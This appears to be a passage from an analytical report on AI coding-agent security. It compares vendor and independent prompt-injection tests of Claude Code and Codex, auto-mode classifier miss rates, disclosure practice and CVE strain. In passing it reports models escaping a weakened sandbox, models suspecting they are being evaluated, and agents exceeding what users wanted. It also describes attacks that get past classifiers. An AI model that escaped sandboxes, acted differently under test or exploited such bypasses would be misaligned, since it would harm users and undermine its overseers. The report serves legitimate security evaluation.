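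### Bounty terms and legal protection

A bounty programme's scope describes what the vendor will pay for, and a vendor can have good reasons to leave real problems out. It may already know about them, be unable to fix them soon, or expect more reports than its staff can read. "Out of scope" therefore means only that the programme doesn't cover a problem, not that the vendor has judged it harmless.

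The terms can also limit what a researcher publishes. OpenAI asks people not to share details while it works on a fix and promises to discuss timing once it has a fix or an adequate mitigation. This sets no fixed date, so a vendor that never finishes a fix could in principle delay publication indefinitely. Researchers can protect themselves by stating a publication date in the first report. Mindgard told HackerOne on 1 June that it intended to publish, then waited six more weeks.

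Legal risk depends heavily on where the test runs. A researcher who attacks a copy of Codex on their own laptop, with their own account and fake secrets, touches nobody else's property but may still break the product's terms of use and lose the account. A test against a vendor's live repository or servers needs the vendor's permission. Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. The US Justice Department has told prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, but companies can still sue.

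These protections were designed for conventional security flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who test AI systems need more. It proposes standard report forms, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a shared system for sending a report to every company whose systems might have the same flaw.

Progress since then has been uneven. OpenAI's November 2025 policy made the handling of conventional flaws more predictable, but excluded model behaviour and directed people to other channels for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the AI Now Institute's researchers noted in July 2026 that their attack on Claude Code and Codex ran code on the user's machine but fell outside both companies' security disclosure policies. Wiz had to send separate reports to six vendors over three weeks. A seventh vendor with the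 same mistake would have learned of it from the publication in July, at the same time as any attacker.

### Machine-written reports

Language models can produce a convincing vulnerability report in seconds, even for a flaw that doesn't exist, and the recipient may need hours to check it. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying bounties at the end of January 2026. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. Such reports also hurt honest researchers, because tired triagers are more likely to reject an unusual report after a quick look.

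Mindgard wonders whether such overload explains Cursor's silence. In its statement, Cursor blames its own failure to follow up and does not mention the volume of reports, so this remains a guess.

Good machine-made reports can overwhelm people too. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public count of candidate flaws that its models had found in open-source software stood at 37,966. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that the confirmed share includes duplicates and findings that the maintainers don't intend to fix, so it measures how many of the reviewed flaws are real, not how many of the reports were useful. It also doesn't cover the candidates that nobody had reviewed.

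Anthropic had sent maintainers 5,087 reports by then. It sent about 63% of these directly, with a warning that they may contain false positives. Maintainers had patched 629, roughly one in eight. Many of the rest may still be waiting, since the company says open-source maintainers are receiving more security reports than before. In these conditions, a researcher who gets no answer for a month learns very little about the quality of the report.

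The CVE system is under similar pressure. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI found that high- and critical-severity CVEs then rose to more than 3.5 times their previous monthly record. The Stack's *Cybersecurity AI now lives in gated communities* describes a programme at breaking point. The CVE Program concedes in its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* that existing processes were not designed for discoveries at this scale, and offers AI companies a trial role as numbering authorities for the vulnerabilities their models find.

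According to *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a post on the opinion blog flyingpenguin, NIST announced on 15 April that it would limit its analysis to CVEs that attackers are known to exploit, that affect software the federal government uses, or that affect designated critical software. A flaw in a coding agent may fit none of these groups, in which case its public score may be the one the vendor or finder chose.

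Some specialists think the alarm is overdone. At a July conference, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that CVE is a naming programme and that rising counts partly reflect better detection (CVE Program, *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes*, 2026). His point also applies to coding agents, whose CVE totals can grow because more people are looking for flaws.

### How strong each confirmation is

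The ranking below concerns one question, whether the flaw existed as the researcher described it. It runs from the strongest confirmation to the weakest.

| Confirmation | Why it counts | What can go wrong |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Repetition by a third party | Someone without a stake gets the same result under recorded conditions | The details or the old version may be unavailable |
| Reproduction by the vendor | The party with most reason to deny the flaw has seen it | Vendors seldom announce it |
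| Rediscovery by another team | Two groups reached it separately | They may have found different flaws |
| A fix | The vendor thought the behaviour worth changing | It may be general hardening, or incomplete |
| A CVE | A numbering authority accepted the claim | The authority may have relied on the researcher's post |
| The researcher's word | Logs and recordings can make it persuasive | Nobody else has checked |

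Vendor reproduction is stronger evidence of a flaw than rediscovery because the vendor runs the researcher's exact test and can read the source code. Rediscovery, though, also suggests that the flaw is easy to find. In Mindgard's case, HackerOne reproduced the flaw. Cursor paid for HackerOne's service, so the reproduction was stronger evidence than Mindgard's word but weaker than a test by someone neither side had hired.

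A CVE's strength as evidence depends on who requested it. When a vendor assigns one to a flaw in its own product and explains the error, as Amazon did, the CVE is an admission and should rank alongside vendor reproduction. VulnCheck's CVE for the Mindgard flaw added a name and a score but no new test.

A detailed fix can also rank higher as evidence. Cursor's August update described exactly how the program's search for Git had changed, which confirms Mindgard's diagnosis better than a release note about "security improvements" would. A silent change is much weaker evidence. Claude Code's warning about links could have been a response to Wiz's report, but Anthropic gives an earlier date and a different reason.

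A refusal belongs in the ranking only if the vendor says it tried the test and got a different result. None of the vendors who refused here said this. For Claude Code's misleading prompt, the evidence is still Wiz's screenshots, a reply from Anthropic that didn't dispute them, and a version number that doesn't fit Anthropic's dates.

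## How vendors test the same products

Vendors also attack their own products. Some of their tests use unreleased models or records of customer activity, so outsiders couldn't run them. But vendors have an interest in the outcome. How far a reader can rely on a result depends largely on who chose the attacks, who saw them before the test, and who could have kept a bad result private.

### Who controls the test

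| Question | In-house test | Commissioned evaluation | Government institute's test |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Who chooses the attacks? | The vendor's staff | Usually the outside firm, after the vendor has set the question | The institute, sometimes with vendors' help |
| Who sees them beforehand? | Often the people who build the safeguard | The firm, and the vendor if the firm shares them | The institute, or everyone if it publishes them |
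| Who may publish? | The vendor | Whoever the contract allows | The institute, though an agreement may restrict it for unreleased models |
| Who can withhold results? | The vendor | Usually the vendor | The institute, and the vendor can prevent a test by refusing access |

Engineers who test a safeguard on cases they already know tend to build it around those cases, which is a greater danger in in-house tests than dishonesty. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three in-house tests of the classifier that reviews actions in auto mode. On 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted.

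Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most informative of the three because the actions really happened. But the engineers had also used these cases to adjust the classifier, so it might miss more in a fresh collection. With only 52 cases, the plausible range is roughly 8% to 30%. The collection also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or that someone flagged later.

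A government institute has no product to sell and doesn't need the vendor's money, but it needs the vendor's cooperation to test an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names three organisations that tested Anthropic's newest model before its November release: the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), METR and Frontier Design. They tested the underlying model, not Claude Code. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR received an early version that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so a test before release can describe a model that customers never use.

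Institutes also offer tests that anyone can run. UK AISI's *CodeIPI* has 45 cases for coding agents, 35 with hidden instructions and ten without. The agent works in a container with no network access, where the testers have planted fake secrets. Outsiders can check how such a test defines success, but vendors can train models on published cases, so a high score may reflect familiarity with those cases. The April 2026 version uses a simple agent built for the test instead of a shipped product. Its detailed analysis covers all 45 cases only for GPT-4o mini and covers five for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models are well behind current ones.

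Keeping the test cases secret prevents such training, but readers must then trust the tester's description of them. Even a secret set becomes outdated. NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the American counterpart of UK AISI, advises testers to keep adapting their attacks because systems that resist known attacks may still have other weaknesses.

Some tests combine these arrangements. UK AISI, CAISI and vendors including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped the security company Gray Swan design a public hijacking competition, apparently the one NIST describes. Outsiders wrote the attacks. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that none of the 13 models resisted all of them.

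### Paid testers against the classifier

In its August 2026 announcement about auto mode, Anthropic set out to show that the mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission prompts. Its best-known evidence is a study of 1,053 paid testers, recruited by a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured, and nothing dangerous ran.

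The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Requiring approval from both a tester and auto mode would have raised the share stopped only from 89% to 89.6%.

In the same data, people caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked and 5% of those it missed. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so a tired reviewer is a poor backup for it.

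The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but testers who clicked quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to present each dangerous command.

The testers were not risking their own code, which may have made them careless, though knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. Their programming experience is unclear because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its article and developers in its chart. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that these doubts probably don't change which reviewer did better, but they make 13.6% a poor estimate of how often developers stop dangerous commands in their own projects.

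Anthropic doesn't say how many distinct commands the classifier's 89% is based on. If many testers saw the same few dozen, the sample of commands is small even though the sample of people is large. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode wrongly blocked harmless commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% from the earlier in-house tests makes this less of a concern, although it comes from an older version and Anthropic's own employees.

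Simon Willison, the developer who coined "prompt injection", wrote on his blog the day after the announcement that he accepted that auto mode was better than constant requests for approval. He also noted that it had let 11% of the commands through and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. The study of testers can't provide that confirmation because it measured how reviewers judge a dangerous command, not whether hidden instructions can make Claude propose one.

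Anthropic also did not compare auto mode with a careful reviewer. It had conceded in its earlier account that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real work. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant harm such as deleting rows from a production database. Actions of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level tested.

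These sessions came from ordinary use, so the comparison avoids the artificial conditions of the paid study. But auto mode was still optional in May and June, and the people who had switched to it may have had different tasks, habits or models from other users.

Because the comparison includes only flagged sessions, auto mode could look safer even if both modes were equally risky. Suppose each mode led to serious harm in six of every 10,000 sessions, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions per 10,000, including all the harmful ones. Harmful sessions would then make up 6% of flagged manual sessions but only 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. Anthropic publishes neither the number of sessions nor the share that its systems flagged in each mode. It also doesn't report whether human graders agreed with the model's scores. The result is compatible with auto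 mode being safer, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

### Apollo's find-fix-retest exercise

In a two-week exercise, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier by adding artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks and kept another for the retest. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

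The 7% covers both sets, including attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so the hidden set is better evidence. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and it missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't give separate miss rates for the hidden set, but if the old version had missed 12% of it, the new one would miss about 8%. That is close enough to 7% to suggest that the classifier had improved in general and hadn't just learned the examples. Because the new version missed some attacks that the old one had caught, a retest should include attacks that the old version stopped.

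Anthropic warns that 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. That warning is fair about accidents, but the miss rate could be higher than 7% against a determined attacker, who would also look for the classifier's weak points.

All of these numbers come from Anthropic. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), published 25 days before Anthropic's article, describes the kinds of test and reports that Anthropic carried out Apollo's recommendations, but gives no miss rates. Neither company states how many attacks there were. Apollo has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with AI developers, since it offers a monitoring product and ends the report by inviting other developers to take part in similar exercises. Keeping the retest attacks from Anthropic guards against Anthropic tuning its product to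 the test, but does not address Apollo's interest in getting more work.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic commissioned the work but didn't see the 72 scenarios in advance. The firm ran each scenario ten times in Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5. An attack succeeded if the agent took an action that could have done irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

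| Product and models | Setting | Attack success rate | Count |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 720 for each model |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Permission checks off | 0.09% on average | About 2 of 2,160, if this covers the same three models |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Automatic review | 5.83% | 42 of 720 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Full access | 19.03% | 137 of 720 |

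The test could hardly show that auto mode reduces the risk of prompt injection, although Anthropic presents the zero as evidence that it does. With permission checks off, the attacks had succeeded about twice, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. Even if auto mode had no effect, both successes would occur in the unprotected runs by chance about one time in four. The zero is reasonable evidence that these Claude models resist these attacks, subject to the statistical limits of 720 repeated attempts, but it is very weak evidence about the classifier.

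The same design was a much better test of Codex's automatic reviewer, where the number of successful attacks fell by about 69%, from 137 to 42. To learn as much about auto mode, Trajectory Labs would have needed attacks that often succeed against Claude when permission checks are off.

The firm had tuned its attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. Anthropic describes the attacks as unseen by every model in the comparison, which is true but doesn't make the test equally hard for all of them. Attacks built for one Claude model might work better on its successors than on GPT-5.6 Sol, which would make the zero result more impressive. But Anthropic may have trained the newer models to resist what had worked on the older one. The test can't separate these effects. An adaptive attacker would have developed attacks against each current product, which nobody did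 here.

Trajectory Labs also gave both products the same browser connection instead of the vendors' own. This made the comparison more even but left out the safeguards in the Chrome extensions that customers use. The substitution matters particularly for OpenAI, whose model did worse on tasks that involved operating a browser through screenshots. Anthropic says readers should treat the results as a measure of "the underlying model" and not of all the safeguards in a given product. This warning is correct, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the test shows what auto mode adds.

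A smaller difference is that GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. Nineteen days after these results, Rehberger published attacks that succeeded against Opus 5 in auto mode. Crosley discusses the conflict between the two findings.

Anthropic's summary claims that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review "on every measure we tested", which goes further than its studies do. As Anthropic describes them, the exercises by Apollo and Trajectory Labs had no human reviewers, so neither could support that comparison. The article closes more cautiously, saying that auto mode doesn't eliminate risk and recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

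### Prompt-injection results in system cards

A system card is a document describing how a vendor tested a new model. Most prompt-injection results in system cards come from tests of the model, sometimes with a few safeguards added, rather than tests of a coding product in its default configuration.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes Gray Swan test results from Anthropic's July card for Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers the browser test in the same card, and VentureBeat covers the February card for Opus 4.6. The OpenAI figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

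| Model | Attacks and attempts | Conditions | Attack success rate |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding setting, 200 attempts | Safeguards off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen control, up to 200 attempts | Safeguards off, then on | 78.6%, then 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts | Comparison of models | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, up to 15 attempts | Comparison of models | 2.0% |
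| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | Browser agent | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's tests with hidden instructions | Tests involving agents | 3.77% on average |

The result for Opus 4.6 is zero in coding but above one half when the model controls a screen, even with safeguards on. A customer who read only the coding result would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model control a screen. Opus 4.6 is several models old, so these rates don't describe current products, but the difference between the two settings is a good reason to ask what kind of task any percentage was measured on.

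An attacker's success rate also depends on the number of attempts. On Gray Swan's test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. That is less than the 3% that independent attempts would produce, presumably because repeated attempts on the same target tend to have the same outcome.

Anthropic's card also reports competitors' results on the same test. Given 15 attempts, attacks succeeded at least once 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark. The 20.0% isn't comparable to OpenAI's own figure of 3.77%, because OpenAI used different attacks and reported an average rather than the chance of at least one success.

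Even the order of OpenAI's models depends on the test. In Anthropic's card, the other versions of GPT-5.6 are less robust than Sol. In OpenAI's tests, the versions called Terra and Luna did slightly better than Sol, with rates of 3.32% and 2.94%. A buyer who relied on Anthropic's card could therefore choose Sol, which did worst of the three in OpenAI's tests.

OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models, to generate the direct attacks in its August update. These attacks, which put hostile text in the chat itself, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05% of the time. An automated attacker can produce far more attempts than human testers. But when one company makes both the attacker and the defender, the attacks may miss the same weaknesses that the defender's designers missed, so an outside attack set is a useful check.

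Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) describes tests that are closer to the shipped coding product. Anthropic ran the model in Claude Code and in screen-control settings, but without the additional safeguards it uses in production. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test in the card. But it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison, so resistance to hidden instructions doesn't imply general resistance to misuse.

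Google's results are harder to compare with these. In mid-2026, VentureBeat compared what four AI companies publish about prompt injection. For Gemini 3.x it lists a model card and a separate report under Google's Frontier Safety Framework, while Anthropic and OpenAI each have a system card. The attack sets differ too. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 with a test set from Gray Swan and UK AISI, the Shade attack tool, and its own browser scenarios, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services. VentureBeat warns that each of these differences makes quick comparisons unreliable. None of these documents reports a test of Google's coding agents in their default configuration.

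Results like these also leave out flaws in the software around the model. In early 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, leak private data through a connection that its sandbox allowed. According to VentureBeat, the attack worked with both the small Haiku model and Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

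### What vendor access makes possible

Vendors can run much larger tests than most outsiders. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which the model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used credentials or files placed outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Unlike Forever's demonstration with Cursor's sandbox, this test gives a rate and a trend across models, although customers don't use the weakened sandbox.

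Vendors can also test a model before customers depend on it, when they can still retrain it or delay its release. They can build variants of the model for comparison. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic used a version with reduced safety training to test how well the model could run a covert influence campaign. Outsiders can't remove part of a model's training, though they can switch off a product's permission checks.

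Test results are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Vendors can partly compensate by examining real sessions, which outsiders rarely see. Anthropic's staff run auto mode by default, and the company describes a session in which the classifier stopped Claude from ending processes across roughly 2,000 pods (the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs). An individual researcher would struggle to recreate a session on that scale.

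Usage data can still mislead. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included at least one blocked action, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". But a classifier that wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions would produce the same figure if sessions averaged about 26 reviewed actions, all of them harmless. Readers can't interpret the 10% without knowing how many of the blocked actions were harmful. Gusto or Anthropic could check a sample of the blocked actions and publish the count without revealing any customer's code.

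## Comparing an independent result with a vendor's result

Two tests of Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode, both published in August 2026, had very different results. In the evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs and published on 7 August, none of 720 attempts succeeded. On 26 August, Rehberger reported that three variants of an attack had run code of his choosing after the user asked for a summary of a web page. Two variants succeeded in three of five attempts each, and the third succeeded in four of five.

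Commentators tended to cite the highest of these rates. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* gives a success rate of "up to 80%", and Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, describes an attack that Rehberger claims works 80% of the time. Across all three variants, the attack succeeded in 10 of 15 runs, or 67%.

Luck can't explain the gap between 67% and zero. Even if the ten runs of each Trajectory scenario count as one result, attacks that worked two-thirds of the time would almost never fail in all 72 scenarios. The gap must come from differences in the attacks or the test conditions, and the tests differed in both.

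### A fixed set of attacks against an adaptive attacker

Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks on an older model before testing Opus 5, whereas Rehberger designed his for Opus 5 in auto mode. A fixed set of attacks like Trajectory's measures how well a product handles those attacks, while an adaptive attacker tests whether someone who studies the product can bypass its defenses.

Suppose one in a hundred kinds of attack works reliably against a product. A tester who tries 72 kinds at random has just under a 50% chance of finding none that work, and would then report a 0% success rate. An attacker who keeps trying new kinds needs about 100 tries on average to find one that works, and can then use it repeatedly. Results as far apart as 0% and 67% can therefore both be correct.

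Anthropic had itself warned, in its July system card for Opus 5, that fixed collections of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security", because a model may resist them and still be vulnerable to new ones. It cited *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025), which reports that stronger adaptive attacks get past defences against prompt injection. The card therefore includes tests that Anthropic classes as adaptive. The results below are for Opus 5 with extended thinking.

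| Setting | Safeguards | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Coding | None | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding | Probes | 200 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Screen control | None | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Screen control | Probes | 200 | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | None | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser | Auto mode | 10 | 0% | 0 of 129 |

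Probes scan incoming material for hidden instructions. Auto mode combines them with the classifier that reviews the agent's actions.

The average success rate per attempt doesn't show how successes are spread across scenarios. In the coding test with probes, only about 14 of 8,000 attempts succeeded, but the attacker succeeded at least once in a tenth of the scenarios. In the screen-control test without safeguards, the average was 0.54%, but all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time.

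The card has no coding result with the whole of auto mode switched on, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the zero that Anthropic published in August. Its browser result is better evidence for auto mode than the Trajectory test, because the unprotected model failed often enough for an improvement to show. About 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded without safeguards, and none succeeded with auto mode. But Anthropic ran this test in Cowork, its agent for office work, which normally uses probes in every mode, and turned them off for the runs without safeguards. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a safeguard that Cowork users have anyway. The Decoder's headline about the browser result suggested that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, but the article explained that the zero holds only with auto mode on.

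Attackers in such tests also adapt to different degrees. Shade, the tool behind the coding results, had learned from attacking earlier models before Anthropic used it on Opus 5. Anthropic has tested its Chrome extension with an automated attacker that tries and combines techniques already known to work and gets 100 attempts per environment. The number of attempts alone can make a large difference. In VentureBeat's account of the screen-control test on Opus 4.6 without safeguards, an attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time with 200. But an automated attacker that recombines known techniques is probably less likely than a skilled person to find a new kind of attack.

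Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favour the attacker, because real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk being detected with every attempt. This argument is weaker for a coding agent that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise unseen on their own copy, then publish one web page for many people's agents to read. The attacker still won't know each victim's project, settings or sandbox, so an attack success rate measured on a researcher's machine may be too high for other people's machines.

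### Versions, routes and definitions of success

Anthropic says the commissioned test used Claude Code 2.1.205. *Permission Denied* (2026), a study of coding agents in locked-down environments, reports that released versions didn't recognise Opus 5 until 2.1.219, and that requests to the model failed in 2.1.206. Trajectory Labs may have used a pre-release build, or a later version for Opus 5 only, but Anthropic's article doesn't explain the mismatch. Nobody can exactly repeat the Opus 5 part of the test without knowing which build was used.

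It is also uncertain which version of Claude Code Rehberger tested, since The Next Web gives only the model and the mode. If he used a normal release, it was 2.1.219 or later. It was probably no later than 2.1.246, the version against which the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) was checked on the day he published. The software may therefore have changed between the two tests, and Anthropic may also have changed the reviewing model on its servers.

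Outside material reached the agent by different routes. Trajectory Labs supplied its own browser connection, while Rehberger attacked Claude Code through its built-in tools. A safeguard that works on one route might fail on the other.

The kind of attack may matter more than the route. On 30 August, Willison accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed malicious instructions from the website. Trajectory Labs tested 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which may have included nothing similar. If so, neither its finding of zero successful attacks nor the resulting upper bound of about 4% is evidence about attacks like Rehberger's. The distinction makes little difference to the developer, because a stranger's web page still led to malicious code running on their machine.

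The testers also defined a successful attack differently. Trajectory Labs required an action that could have done irreversible harm, while Rehberger only required that his code ran. His code was harmless, so a strict grader might not count it under Trajectory Labs' definition, although a real attacker could have run something destructive instead. A phishing attack that fooled the agent would count for Trajectory Labs but not for Rehberger.

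### What each result supports

Rehberger calls his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", which is a fair description. If his 15 runs were independent, the plausible success rate for the three variants together is about 38% to 88%. That range is wide, but even a 38% success rate would be serious for anyone who faces the attack. The runs don't measure how many other attacks would work, or how hard they would be to find.

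He also didn't test Anthropic's main claim, that auto mode is at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. Testing it would require a group of people in Manual mode facing the same attack. They might well have approved every step, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study stopped only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. Auto mode can be easy for a skilled attacker to bypass and still be safer than an inattentive person.

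Anthropic's zero is also valid for the 72 scenarios tested, but it does not show that attackers could no longer get through. On 8 July, a month before Anthropic published, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reported code execution in Claude Code in auto mode with three models, including Sonnet 5. Trajectory Labs later recorded no successes in 720 attempts against Sonnet 5, using a version of Claude Code only six numbers after the last one the institute listed. Anthropic may have strengthened a safeguard in between, but the different attacks are enough to explain the different results.

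### Anthropic's answer and its public claims

According to Crosley, Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and told him that the behaviour was working as designed. Crosley paraphrases the company as calling auto mode a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security, so the wording may be his rather than Anthropic's. He also attributes to Anthropic the view that the real protection is operating-system isolation and limits on network access, but The Next Web presents this as Rehberger's own argument. The Register reported the finding and got no reply from Anthropic.

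The answer is consistent with the warnings in Anthropic's documentation and August article. A company can reasonably claim to have reduced a risk without promising to stop every attack.

Anthropic called auto mode a convenience feature when somebody got past it. That fits less well with how its staff have promoted the feature, and a customer who had heard their claims would not expect it. Cat Wu of Anthropic told a conference audience in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as writing that Opus 5 "is very hard to prompt inject successfully". ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* has a longer version of the quotation, which adds that with probes and auto mode, the success rate "drops to ~0". The July system card calls auto mode "our strongest set of safeguards".

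Cherny's claim is about prompt injection, so it may still hold under the narrow definition of that term that Willison accepted. Wu's claim doesn't hold if she meant it literally, but Willison quotes only part of her answer, and she may have qualified it.

"Working as designed" is a policy answer, meaning that Rehberger's attack broke no promise Anthropic had made. The company had similarly told Wiz that misleading approval prompts fell outside its threat model. But Anthropic used safety results to justify the new default, so an attack that succeeds in most runs is relevant to whether that justification needs revising, even if the company doesn't consider the attack a vulnerability. Anthropic's August article, updated on 22 October, still presents the zero and doesn't mention Rehberger's finding.

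By September, Anthropic was also offering customers an open-source sandbox that security teams can audit, which is closer to the protection Rehberger recommends. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes the sandbox alongside the classifier. The article doesn't connect the sandbox with his report, and Anthropic may have planned it long before.

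### Strengths and typical errors

| | Independent research | Vendor's own or commissioned test |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Question answered | Can someone get past this safeguard? | How often do these attacks succeed, and does a change help? |
| Choice of attacks | The researcher searches until one works | A set fixed in advance, or an automated attacker |
| Sample size | Often a handful of runs | Hundreds or thousands of runs, sometimes from a few dozen scenarios |
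| Configuration | Usually the shipped product, with details missing | Named versions, sometimes with test tools in place of the product's own |
| Access | Whatever a customer has | Unreleased models, server records and real sessions |
| Incentive to publish | A successful attack attracts attention and a failed one rarely does | A good result helps sales and a bad one can stay private |
| Typical error | Treating one working attack as the normal case | Treating a low rate on known attacks as safety against new ones |

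The table has exceptions, such as Zhu and colleagues, who ran nearly 2,000 attempts without a vendor's help. But it describes the August conflict well, and the typical errors in its last row mislead readers in opposite directions. Averaging the two results, 0% and 67%, wouldn't give an accurate figure for either Trajectory's attacks or Rehberger's.

If a single failure would be disastrous, an independent demonstration that a safeguard can fail is enough reason not to rely on that safeguard alone. A vendor's test is more useful for deciding whether a new version resists known attacks better than the old one, provided that the attacks and settings stayed the same.

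### Where outsiders and vendors have agreed

Independent researchers and vendors agree most easily when the flaw is in ordinary code. The Polish article *Alarm dla deweloperów* (Bezpieczeństwo IT) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaws Check Point had found in Claude Code. The same project files produced the same behaviour every time, so the two companies had no success rate to dispute.

An attack on Codex that depends on the model's choices worked in both an independent test and a commissioned one. The AI Now Institute got past automatic review with GPT-5.5, and Trajectory Labs did so in 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) with GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic paid for the Trajectory test and had an obvious interest in a bad result for its competitor. The institute criticises both companies and had no such interest, so its result makes the shared finding more convincing. Because the tests used different models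 and versions, they support the general conclusion that automatic review in Codex could fail in mid-2026, but the institute's result can't confirm the 5.83% rate.

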